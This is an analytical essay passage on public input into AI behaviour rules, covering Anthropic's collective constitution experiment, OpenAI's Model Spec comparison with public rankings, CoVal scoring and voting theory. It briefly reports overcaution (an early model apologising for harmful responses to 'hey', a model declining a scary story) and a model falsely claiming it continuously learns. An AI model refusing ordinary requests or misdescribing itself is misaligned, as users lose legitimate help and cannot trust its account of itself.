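Huang and colleagues also found little polarisation. Their index is 1 − |a − d|, where a and d are the shares of voters who agree and disagree, so it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 80% of voters agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed. They suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But participants judged abstract statements without seeing how a model would apply them, and they never had to choose between two good things. Most people can agree that an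 AI should be fair while disagreeing about what fairness requires when an AI ranks job applicants.

### From statements to principles

After moderation, the organisers still had many similar statements. Three people independently decided which to merge and settled their differences by consensus. They worried that a long, repetitive constitution might not work in training. They also thought it would be arbitrary to give an idea extra weight because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. But keeping the duplicates would have better preserved majority opinions, and Anthropic was unsure whether the organisers had made the right trade-off.

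This uncertainty was justified, because merging statements does not remove weights. An idea that appears in more principles still comes up more often in training, and the organisers merged statements on some topics much more than on others. They turned 13 statements about reliability and honesty into eight principles, but reduced three about racism and sexism to one, and three about disability to one. Reliability and honesty went from having about four times as many entries as racism and sexism to having eight times as many. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

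The organisers then rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses, usually beginning "Choose the response that", so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They had considered quoting each statement unchanged in a fixed request for the response most consistent with it. This would have required less editing, but they preferred the style that had worked before.

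Even a light rewrite could change a statement's meaning. "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" is a prohibition. The corresponding principle prefers the response "least likely to provide information without high confidence", so if both responses are guesses, it still favors the less reckless one. Another principle is "Choose the response that is least scary." Whoever proposed it may have wanted an AI that wasn't frightening to deal with. When the researchers asked the model trained on the public's principles for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one.

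The final document contained 75 principles, which the organisers did not weight by importance. "Choose the response that is more convenient" therefore formally counted as much as the principle against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Group-aware consensus would have been a poor guide to importance anyway, because it measures how widely people agree, not how much they care. The organisers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, one principle favours responses "without filter", while others favour courtesy and avoiding harm.

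### Choices made during training

The researchers trained two models about the size of Claude Instant, a smaller Claude model, to save time and stay within their budget. They named the models Public and Standard, after the constitutions used to train them. Both models had the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, number of training steps and random seed, so that differences in behaviour would come from the constitutions.

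Anthropic also used the same prompts to train both models. A principle has little influence on training if the prompts never raise the issue it covers. A rule about adapting to people with disabilities, for example, is little help in choosing between two responses about how to pick a lock. Anthropic calls sharing the prompts "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to them. The researchers noticed the problem too late to change course.

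The first versions of both models were annoying. One responded to "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful responses. The researchers traced this to the preference model, which had been trained on so much harmlessness data that it rewarded harmless responses much more than helpful ones. Guided by human evaluations, they reduced the weight of that data until the balance seemed right. The public had endorsed both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers decided how much each should count. Few users would want the apologetic version, but the researchers could have fixed it with many different weightings.

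### What changed in the model

The researchers judged that the two constitutions overlapped in about half of their concepts. They gave each principle a one- or two-word label, compared the labels, and discussed borderline cases. The public constitution emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour.

On most tests, the models performed about equally well. Elo scores, which come from chess, turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into a rating.

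| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Accounts of the harmlessness result differ. The October 2023 post reported no significant differences, and in December Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a memo for policymakers, stated that people found the models "equally helpful and harmless". In 2024 Huang and colleagues reported that the Standard model's 22-point lead was "only just statistically significant", although their abstract described the models as equivalent. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The repeated references to harmlessness in Anthropic's constitution may help explain this small advantage.

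The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured this with BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it has too little information. A question might ask whether an old man or a young man struggled with a phone, without giving any evidence. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model on all nine dimensions, which included age, religion and disability. The reduction was especially large for disability, and the researchers suggest that the public's accessibility principle may explain this. That is plausible, but they report only one final model for each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

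The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans of different political views. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and changing the constitution did not measurably change this. But the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. The researchers think this happened because it more often declined to give an opinion. The result is consistent with participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which would not answer a poll the way they would.

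On questions with a factual answer, the Public model was often more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landings were real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. The researchers chose prompts like this to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models differed in ordinary use. The Public model also claimed that it was "designed to continuously learn and improve", whereas the Standard model correctly explained that conversations did not change it. A principle that favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement" may have encouraged this claim, despite the many principles about honesty.

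None of these tests directly measured whether the Public model followed the public's rules, and Huang and colleagues had no other measure that did. More than a year after the experiment, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far models trained this way follow specific principles. The evidence supports only the conclusion that changing the constitution changed the model and that some of the changes fit the new text.

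### How good were the safeguards?

The researchers knew that their choices could bias the result, and they tried not to favour any particular outcome. They set moderation criteria in advance, had several people independently split and merge the statements, used a numerical score for selection, and published the data and code.

Setting criteria in advance makes it harder to reject a statement out of dislike. But a criterion such as "irrelevant" still requires judgement, and the rule against infeasible requests was a decision about what the public could ask for. Independent coding catches individual mistakes, but not assumptions that the coders share. The four people who turned the statements into principles, two from Anthropic and two from CIP, also led the project.

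Publication is the best of these safeguards, because outsiders can trace a principle back to the statements behind it and find errors. For example, in the published table of merged statements, the entry on diversity repeats two statements about asking users for clarification, so it does not show where the diversity principle came from. Anyone could also use the voting data to test a different cut-off or number of groups, and Huang and colleagues recommend that future work check how sensitive the results are to such choices. Nobody seems to have published such a reanalysis.

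The main objection is that Anthropic's own document shaped the public constitution. It determined how many ideas the public constitution could contain, influenced its style, supplied a third of the seeds and gave the researchers a reason to merge statements. The public could not have chosen a constitution of ten rules, or one of 200. This design makes sense for a controlled experiment, because similar length and style make it easier to attribute differences between the models to the content. But if the aim is to find out what the public wants, the developer limited the public's choices without asking.

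The shared prompts and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness were probably more serious limits than the cut-off. Both affected how strongly each principle could influence the model, and participants had no say in either. The researchers took the number 95 from an existing document and could not easily have predicted which statements it would favour. Statements just below the line also had broad support, so admitting a few more would have lengthened the constitution without obviously changing its character.

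CIP called the project a success but acknowledged that it was "necessarily imperfect". It hoped that communities around the world would use similar techniques to train models for their own needs. But Anthropic reports that the team was unsure whether it could have trained the models without working very closely with the original developers of Constitutional AI. A community that wrote its own constitution might therefore still have depended on the company to train a model on it.

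### Public input since 2023

Anthropic has since consulted many more people, but its larger exercises have asked about hopes and fears instead of having people vote on rules. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what worried them. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part. The group was far more international than the 2023 sample, but it left out people who did not use Claude.

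For a second exercise that reached beyond Anthropic's customers, the company had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how to build and deploy AI.

These exercises can still affect Claude. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says the team behind the interviews uses its findings to change the model's behaviour and develop new evaluations. But participants in 2023 could use a published formula to check whether a statement was included, while interviewees have no comparable way to check what happened to the hopes and fears they shared.

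In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution with a new document that, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), sets out the company's own vision for Claude's values. Anthropic has also sought advice on the constitution. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values* reports that the company met religious leaders and philosophers in 2026. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches AI ethics and attended a meeting in April, said that Anthropic wanted feedback on the document from different wisdom traditions. The company chose whom to invite, and the guests gave advice but did not vote.

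## What did OpenAI decide when it compared its Model Spec with public opinion?

When OpenAI consulted the public in 2025, it already had a Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, which covers topics from weapons to tone of voice. OpenAI wanted to find out where people disagreed with these rules and whether to change them, whereas Anthropic had built a new constitution from statements that participants approved. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the principle that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. But OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers that people compared, interpreted their choices and approved the resulting changes.

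### Who took part and what they saw

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. They could explain their views in their native language, but they had to be able to read English, which most of the world's people cannot. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, so Americans had about eight times their proportional share of the input. The others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan.

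Participants judged possible chatbot answers instead of reading the Spec or voting on its rules. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts that a user might send to a chatbot. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a stored copy of OpenAI's post, includes a request for "a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini" that allows explicit language. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers from best to worst and explained their choices. They also rated prepared criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

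Concrete cases improve on the abstract statements in Anthropic's experiment, but a ranking doesn't show the rule behind it. Someone who ranks the most explicit version of the novella last may object to explicit sex, or may just think that version is badly written.

OpenAI chose the prompts in advance. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project with the same participants, lists the twelve parts of the Spec that the prompts covered, including fairness, objectivity, empathy, erotica and the targeted manipulation of political views. The researchers picked these parts because people could plausibly disagree about the values involved. The list does not include the chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. Participants could therefore show that they wanted a franker or more cautious assistant, but had little chance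 to show that they wanted someone else to control it.

Participants could also rank only the four answers they were given, although they could describe a better one in their own words. According to OpenAI, three of the answers came from a model and were meant to represent different realistic opinions about the best response. The fourth came from GPT-4o, an existing OpenAI model. If none of the four reflected how a devout Kenyan or a Dutch sex educator would reply to a teenager's question, those participants could not rank the answer they preferred.

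### The Model Spec Ranker

The researchers gave the Spec's text to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same four answers by applying the Spec's rules. They called this the Model Spec Ranker and compared its rankings with people's.

On average, participants agreed with the Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and humility, fairness, and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on the limits on what an assistant may say, in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

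The overall figure depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose people agreed with the Ranker 90% of the time on honesty and 60% of the time on erotica. The average would be 80% with two honesty prompts for every erotica prompt, and 70% if the ratio were reversed. The pattern of disagreement across topics is more informative than the average, although GPT-5 Thinking also influenced that pattern by grading how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Spec. The researchers calculated a section's agreement from the conversations with the top grade.

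The Ranker also had to interpret vague rules. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. If a user asks for an essay against vaccination, one reading of the rule ranks a plain, persuasive essay first. Another ranks an essay with a note on the medical evidence first, because the model should also be objective under the Spec. If most participants prefer the essay with the note, they agree with the Spec under the second reading but not the first. OpenAI accepts that nobody can apply such an incomplete document without bias, and that a different model might apply it differently.

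A more serious problem is that OpenAI had already trained the Ranker on human preference data. When the Ranker agreed with participants, it may have been following the Spec or choosing the kind of answer people usually like. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same model without the Spec, or with some of its rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, they could learn little about the Spec from that figure. OpenAI acknowledges that the training probably influenced the Ranker, but reports no such test in its post.

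### From disagreements to proposals

The researchers tried two ways of turning the largest gaps into changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations from cases where participants and the Ranker disagreed, then proposed new wording. The Ranker ranked the answers again under that wording, and proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants' went forward. The researchers gave the reasoning model either large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, or one conversation at a time, which allowed closer attention to each. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

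The automated route depends on the Ranker both to find the gaps and to test the repairs. A sentence that changes GPT-5 Thinking's rankings can pass the test even if another model or an OpenAI employee would read it differently. OpenAI warns that the results can change with the underlying model.

The test also favours majorities. If 60% of participants want explicit scenes in the novella and 40% do not, changing the rule to permit them raises agreement on that comparison from 40% to 60%. This looks like an improvement, but it only changes which group gets its way. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements, and the possibility of several defaults, to future work.

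In the other version, a researcher read through people's preferences and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether each participant's written explanation supported, opposed or did not address each change. The researcher could notice things that the automated version missed. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value an assistant that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a person has to spend time reading thousands of explanations, and OpenAI expects the method to work less well as the number of participants grows.

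It also leaves the researcher to decide how much support is enough. Suppose 100 people explain their rankings, and twelve support a proposed rule, three oppose it and 85 don't mention it. The rule is supported by 80% of those who mentioned it, but only 12% of all participants. Participants were explaining why they preferred one answer to another, so they had no reason to comment on a rule that nobody had shown them. OpenAI concedes that going from single conversations to general rules is "not an exact science", and that to be sure, it would have to ask people directly about each proposed change and its effects. It did not ask the participants about the final proposals.

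### Internal review

The researchers sorted the surviving proposals into clarifications, which made the Spec's wording less ambiguous while fitting its existing principles, and changes of principle, which conflicted with those principles. OpenAI's internal reviewers could then adopt, defer or set aside each proposal.

OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the affected rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set or change the system rules below them. Instructions from developers come next, then those from users. Guidelines come last, and the assistant can drop them when the context implies that it should. For example, a request to talk like a pirate implies permission to swear. This order protects safety rules from a temporary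 majority, but it also means that public input has the least influence on the rules that users cannot change for themselves, whereas users who dislike a guideline can ask the assistant to ignore it.

OwnYourAI, which sells AI services, summarizes the study in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), describing one of the changes OpenAI adopted and two proposals it held back.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
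|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing permission |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

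The adopted change was small. The old wording already allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording, in the October Spec, keeps that condition and makes clear that the permission covers content about a particular candidate. The example that follows is a speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election.

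Two other passages in the October Spec may have come from the study, since they fit its findings. Under one, the assistant should respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent as it would to explicit ones. The example is a user who has lost their job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The other clarifies that the assistant may criticise pseudoscientific practices such as "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people.

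A rule's place in the hierarchy can't fully explain which changes OpenAI adopted, because the adopted wording is in the root-level section on political manipulation. Content also mattered, since the adopted wording confirmed something OpenAI already permitted, while the two failed proposals would have relaxed restrictions it wanted to keep, at least for now.

The case for refusing tailored political content is strong. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two who plans to vote for Candidate X asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give him general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests, but it should not build a case around his personal circumstances. Otherwise a campaign could pose as each voter it wants to persuade and collect the most effective arguments. The harm appears only when thousands of people make such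 requests about somebody else, so a participant who judged this conversation alone might reasonably prefer the tailored answer, since the man asked for it and nobody else seems to be affected.

OpenAI has kept to this position. Its help page on political campaigning bars campaigns from producing individualised or segmented messages for distribution, even if a person checks them first, and from producing campaign emails and texts aimed at everyone. So the assistant may write a speech for Candidate X, but other company rules, which participants were not asked about, limit what a campaign may do with the assistant's help.

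On erotica, by contrast, OpenAI and the participants seem to have wanted roughly the same thing. The October Spec still restricts erotica to contexts such as art, science and news, but it says that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" since 2024 and that OpenAI was exploring how to offer one. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotic answers without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the assistant. These are good reasons to delay if the company is working on safeguards, but they would weaken if the delay had no end, and OpenAI set no date for returning to the proposal.

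Even an adopted change may not reach users immediately. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company admits that the models in its products do not yet fully match it.

### CoVal and the fourth root

The August study worked mainly from people's rankings and explanations. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues published CoVal, a dataset of the criteria that the same participants had rated and written. It is meant to show why people prefer one answer to another. For each prompt, participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 (the assistant should strongly avoid this) to 10 (it should certainly do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants didn't see.

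Language models then removed criteria that were irrelevant, unclear or impossible to apply, such as a request to both be neutral and take a side. This left 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria, or 15.4 per prompt. An average of 16.7 people contributed to each prompt, which is a small sample. If 60% of the public preferred one answer to another, a majority of 17 randomly chosen people would prefer the less popular answer about one time in five.

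The full version of CoVal keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. To score an answer, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion it satisfies:

contribution = r̄ × n^(1/4)

where r̄ is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. They then divide the total by the highest score that any answer could achieve.

Suppose 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, and one person writes another criterion and rates it 10. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the first criterion contributes 5 × 2 = 10. The fourth root of 1 is 1, so the second also contributes 10, and the two tie. The table compares the fourth root with other ways of counting raters. The last column estimates the share of the total weight on an average prompt that would go to criteria participants wrote themselves, if all criteria had equally strong ratings and everyone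 rated the same six prepared ones.

| How the number of raters counts | Rated 5 by 16 people | Rated 10 by its author | Share of weight for participants' own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 10 | 61% |
| Fourth root | 10 | 10 | 44% |
| Square root | 20 | 10 | 28% |
| Every rater counts fully | 80 | 10 | 9% |

Hitzig and colleagues say they wanted to give more weight to criteria that more people had rated, but with diminishing returns. That aim is sensible, since the prepared criteria had many raters only because the researchers showed them to everyone. But a square root would also have given diminishing returns, and it would have made the first criterion count twice as much as the second. The researchers do not claim that their rule is the best, and they published the data partly so that others could try different ones.

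The fourth root also gives individuals very different amounts of influence. If one of the 16 raters raises their rating by a point, the average rises by a sixteenth of a point and the contribution by an eighth. If a criterion's sole author does the same, its contribution rises by one point, eight times as much.

No one else had a chance to object to the author's idea, either. If the other 15 people on the prompt had rated it −2, its average rating would have been −1.25, and an answer that followed it would have lost 2.5 points instead of gaining 10. Duplicate ideas add to the distortion. If four participants independently write the same criterion and each rates it 10, the four copies contribute 40 in total. If the researchers had merged them into one criterion with four raters, it would have contributed about 14.

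### What the core version leaves out

The researchers also made a shorter version called CoVal-core. With help from language models and human reviewers, they rewrote all the criteria as things an answer should do, merged those that overlapped, and kept up to four per prompt, choosing the ones with the highest average ratings that were compatible with one another. Each counts equally. About 95% of prompts have four.

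This avoids the fourth root but requires more editorial decisions. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants on average favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that did not scold him. The core version includes neither. It requires a warning about the legal risks, a challenge to sexist stereotypes and the business case for women in leadership, and it rules out encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. Most people would accept such an answer, but the core version leaves out the dispute over whether an assistant should tell the manager he is wrong.

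In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the assistant should avoid expressing personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These criteria seem incompatible, and a religious parent from almost any of the countries in the study might reject the second. In the published example, GPT-5's chat version gets full marks for the second criterion, although its answer mostly leaves a blank for parents to fill in with their own beliefs. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

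The researchers tested whether the scores predicted people's preferences in a second study, which used 140 of the prompts and 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first study. For each prompt, people ranked the most popular answer from the first study, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different CoVal scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

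CoVal did better at predicting the group's overall ranking. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the group, and the core version 76%. These figures are consistent with the lower one. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a score that puts A first matches the group's order but is wrong about 40% of its members. The group's ranking also came from an aggregation rule. The researchers averaged the positions that each answer received, which gives the same order as the Borda count, so they were testing one way of combining people's values against another.

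The two versions of CoVal agreed on about 90% of pairs. Choosing between thousands of weighted criteria and a short list of equally weighted ones therefore made little difference for these answers. But all three answers to each prompt were versions of the same popular original. The choice of criteria might matter more if the answers took opposite sides.

On the original answers from the first study, the full version matched the group's order on 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%. These figures are surprisingly low compared with the Model Spec Ranker's 80%, since the same participants had rated or written the criteria. The researchers may have measured agreement differently in the two cases, and adding up criteria is a crude way to judge an answer. But we would also expect this gap if the Ranker relied partly on what it learned in training about people's tastes.

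Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis. They warn that a model trained to get high scores might learn to write long answers that meet the criteria only superficially. If a company used CoVal for training, the exponent in the formula would affect what the model learned. For now, the exponent affects only how researchers describe disagreement, and anyone who dislikes it can recalculate the scores with a different one.

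### Why OpenAI keeps the final say

OpenAI's main argument for internal review is that participants could not see everything that mattered. They judged single conversations, whereas the reviewers also considered whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation possible, whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and which changes the company was already making. OpenAI adds in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that nobody can keep all of a model's behaviours, its training and their consequences in their head. Anyone at OpenAI can therefore propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from many parts of the company approve the final version.

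The argument about unseen consequences justifies some kind of check, because it would be careless for a company to publish whatever 1,000 people preferred without asking how others might abuse it. The argument about complexity supports having many reviewers with different expertise, but it doesn't show that they should all work for OpenAI. An outside expert on election law could also assess tailored political messages, and would not share the company's interest in the answer. The Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, so a reviewer at OpenAI may reject a popular proposal for the company's sake as well as the public's.

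OpenAI also has a fair practical reason to keep unready features out of the Spec. A rule the company can't yet carry out would mislead readers about how the assistant behaves, and OpenAI says the Spec usually aims no more than about three months ahead of what its models do. But this limit also means that which of the public's wishes can become rules depends on OpenAI's product plans, because a proposal has to wait until the company decides to build what it requires.

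The review works as a veto, because OpenAI did not commit to adopting a change at any level of public support. Even a unanimous proposal could have failed. In Anthropic's experiment, however, a statement that passed moderation and scored above the cut-off went into the constitution. Anthropic could commit to this more easily because it was training an experimental model, while OpenAI was considering changes to the rules for products that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI did publish its reasons for holding back the two proposals, which at least lets outsiders dispute them.

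The March account lists collective alignment among the ways OpenAI gathers public feedback but announces no new round. The CoVal follow-up tested the scores with new answers and some new participants, but it wasn't meant to revise the Spec. It did show that OpenAI could reach most of the original participants again. When 685 of them came back to rank more answers, the researchers could also have shown them the new political wording and asked whether it was what they had meant.

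## How much power does this discretion give the designer?

OpenAI's reviewers knew what participants preferred before they decided which proposals to adopt, and nobody outside the company could overrule them. A town council that picks a voting rule before anyone votes has much less power. Both have influence, because a different choice might have led to a different result. But control is the ability to get the result you want, and the council has little of it. Critics who say that aggregation returns power to the designer need to show that the designer has control, which is much harder to prove than influence.

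The designer can control the result only if four conditions hold. The designer must know the profile of people's values, or predict it well enough to tell which choice favours which result. The designer must still be free to choose after learning this. There must be several defensible choices, at least one of which leads to the result the designer wants. Finally, nobody else can be able to object successfully.

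In a 2021 Minneapolis election, an official who picked the voting rule could have changed the winner but would have had little control over who won. Voters in the city's second ward chose a council member by successive elimination. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) analyses the ballots once only three candidates remained. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Worlobah won the seat, but Arab had the most first choices. The Borda count needs a convention for ballots that leave candidates out, and three different conventions each put a different candidate last. To change the winner on purpose, the official would have had to predict a race in which ten voters switching from Worlobah to Arab would have reversed the final count.

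### What a reasonable rule rules out

Even a designer who knows everyone's preferences can't get every result from a reasonable rule. A rule that respects unanimity never chooses an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. When people rank all the options without ties, the remaining options are called the Pareto set.

Suppose the panel of three deciding how an assistant should answer questions about an election considers two more options. The assistant could send users to the electoral office's website (Link) or give the facts with a long disclaimer (Padded).

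| Panel member | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link | Facts | Padded | Views | Decline |
| 2 | Views | Decline | Facts | Padded | Link |
| 3 | Decline | Facts | Padded | Views | Link |

All three members prefer Facts to Padded, so the Pareto set contains only the other four options. Link is in the set only because member 1 likes it best, and it loses to every other option by two votes to one.

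The uncovered set, which the political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980, is smaller. One option covers another if it beats that option head to head and also beats everything that option beats. Facts covers Padded because it beats Padded, Views and Link, and Padded beats only Views and Link. Every other option covers Link, which beats nothing. That leaves Facts, Views and Decline in the uncovered set. Facts, for example, is uncovered because only Decline beats it, and Decline loses to Views, which Facts beats.

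A chair who holds a series of majority votes can get a result outside even the weaker limit. Facts beats Link, Decline beats Facts, Views beats Decline, and Padded beats Views, so the panel ends up with Padded although everyone prefers Facts to it. This is a small example of McKelvey's theorem, and the chair's method works only if members treat each vote as the last. If they look ahead, the same order of votes produces Decline. Miller showed that when members look ahead, the result of such a series stays within the uncovered set.

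With many voters, the Pareto set hardly restricts the designer, because an option stays in the set if even one person ranks it first. All five policies in the 55-voter example were in the set. The uncovered set is much more restrictive, and if one option beats all the others head to head, the set contains only that option. But plurality and the Borda count can choose an option outside the uncovered set, so it restricts only designers who have to use a rule that always chooses from it.

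Agreement among the voters is a stronger limit. If more than half of them rank an option first, it wins under plurality, a runoff, successive elimination and pairwise majority. The Borda count can still elect a different option unless the majority is large enough. With four options, one that more than three quarters of voters rank first wins under all five rules.

### How often do rules disagree in practice?

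Political scientists have long disputed how much real voting resembles the panel's cycle. William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that elections cannot reveal a popular will, because different rules give different results and politicians can create and exploit cycles. In one of his cases, from 1956, the US House of Representatives amended a bill for federal school funding to deny the money to states with segregated schools, then rejected the amended bill. Riker thought the original bill would have passed, and that some of its opponents had supported the amendment to kill the bill.

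If so, the House preferred the amended bill to the original, the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended one. *Collective agency and positive political theory* explains that in a cycle like this, every alternative has a majority behind it, and the procedure determines which majority wins. But the House never voted between the original bill and no bill, so the claim that there was a cycle depends on Riker's view of what its members wanted. Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's main cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the supposed cycles came from mistaken reconstructions of people's preferences.

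Evidence from ballots mostly supports Mackie. When one option beats every other head to head, a designer has no cycle at the top to exploit. *BallotRank* (2026) found such an option in 536 of 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates, and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) found one in 419 of 421 American elections, although many of these are probably the same contests. *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners* (Regenwetter and Grofman, 1998) reconstructed rankings from ballots on which voters had marked every candidate they approved of. Only one of its seven datasets produced any cycles.

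Clear winners are less common outside politics. Only 73.6% of the 22,309 online polls in *BallotRank* had an option that beat all the others, though ties may explain some of the rest. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, treated sports results, music charts and other rankings as if they were ballots. They found a clear winner in 86% of cases overall, but in only 37% of those based on rankings of cities by twelve measures of quality of life. Decisions about an AI's behaviour may be more like the city rankings than elections, because an assistant's answers can differ in honesty, caution, warmth and length at once, while candidates for office often line up roughly from left to right.

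Rules can also disagree when there is no cycle, and how often they do depends on which rules the designer may choose from. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 elections, found that successive elimination and pairwise methods agreed "an overwhelming amount of the time". *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, compares pairwise majority, the Borda count and plurality in four five-candidate elections of the American Psychological Association and reports that the three largely agreed. In American elections, McCune and McCune found the widest gap between plurality and a version of the Borda count, and those two picked the same winner about 76% of the time.

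Different voting rules are more likely to produce different winners when opinion is polarised. In the three-candidate simulations in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, successive elimination elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score 0.3% of the time when opinion was spread evenly over two dimensions, and 12% of the time when opinion was sharply polarised on both.

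Even the widest of these gaps would give a designer only modest control. Suppose a designer can see the votes and then choose between plurality and that version of the Borda count. There are four candidates, and the designer's favourite is equally likely to be any of them. Under a fixed rule, the favourite wins 25% of the time. The choice helps only in the 24% of elections where the two rules disagree, and there it raises the favourite's chance to 50%. Overall, the favourite wins 31% of the time, six percentage points more than under a fixed rule.

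### Decisions that come before the rule

All these limits apply to a fixed set of voters, options and answers. No rule that respects unanimity can choose Padded while Facts is on the list, because all three members prefer Facts. But if the designer leaves Facts off, there is no remaining option that all three prefer to Padded. Padded then joins both the Pareto set and the uncovered set, and a rule that respects unanimity could choose it.

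A designer who controls the agenda can change the outcome mainly by excluding the option that would have won. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that successive elimination almost always avoided the spoiler effect, in which removing losing candidates changes the winner. Adding or removing unpopular options under that rule will therefore usually leave the winner unchanged.

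A designer can create agreement by choosing whose values count. If the designer leaves out everyone who objects to an option, the people who remain support it unanimously, and every reasonable rule selects it. Changing the wording of a question can have almost as much effect, because it changes the answers that the rule combines. In a 1941 experiment by Donald Rugg, 46% of Americans said that the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy. When he asked a comparable group whether it should "allow" them, 62% said no. A designer could therefore determine whether a majority favored restricting these speeches by choosing which verb to use.

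Baum's 2024 analysis of manipulation covers these earlier decisions as well as the rule. He separates what people can do when they design the system from what they can do once it is running, such as killing rivals so that only allies' values are left to count.

Designers have simpler methods, such as admitting only allies or asking loaded questions. Observers might notice those, but Baum also describes several defensible options for each of three decisions. Designers could give standing to every being that holds moral values, only to those that exist now, or only to those that meet some moral standard. They could measure people's values as they are, as they would be after full reflection, or as an AI extrapolates them. They could count everyone equally, give more weight to more advanced beings, or give more weight to stronger convictions. That makes 27 combinations of defensible choices.

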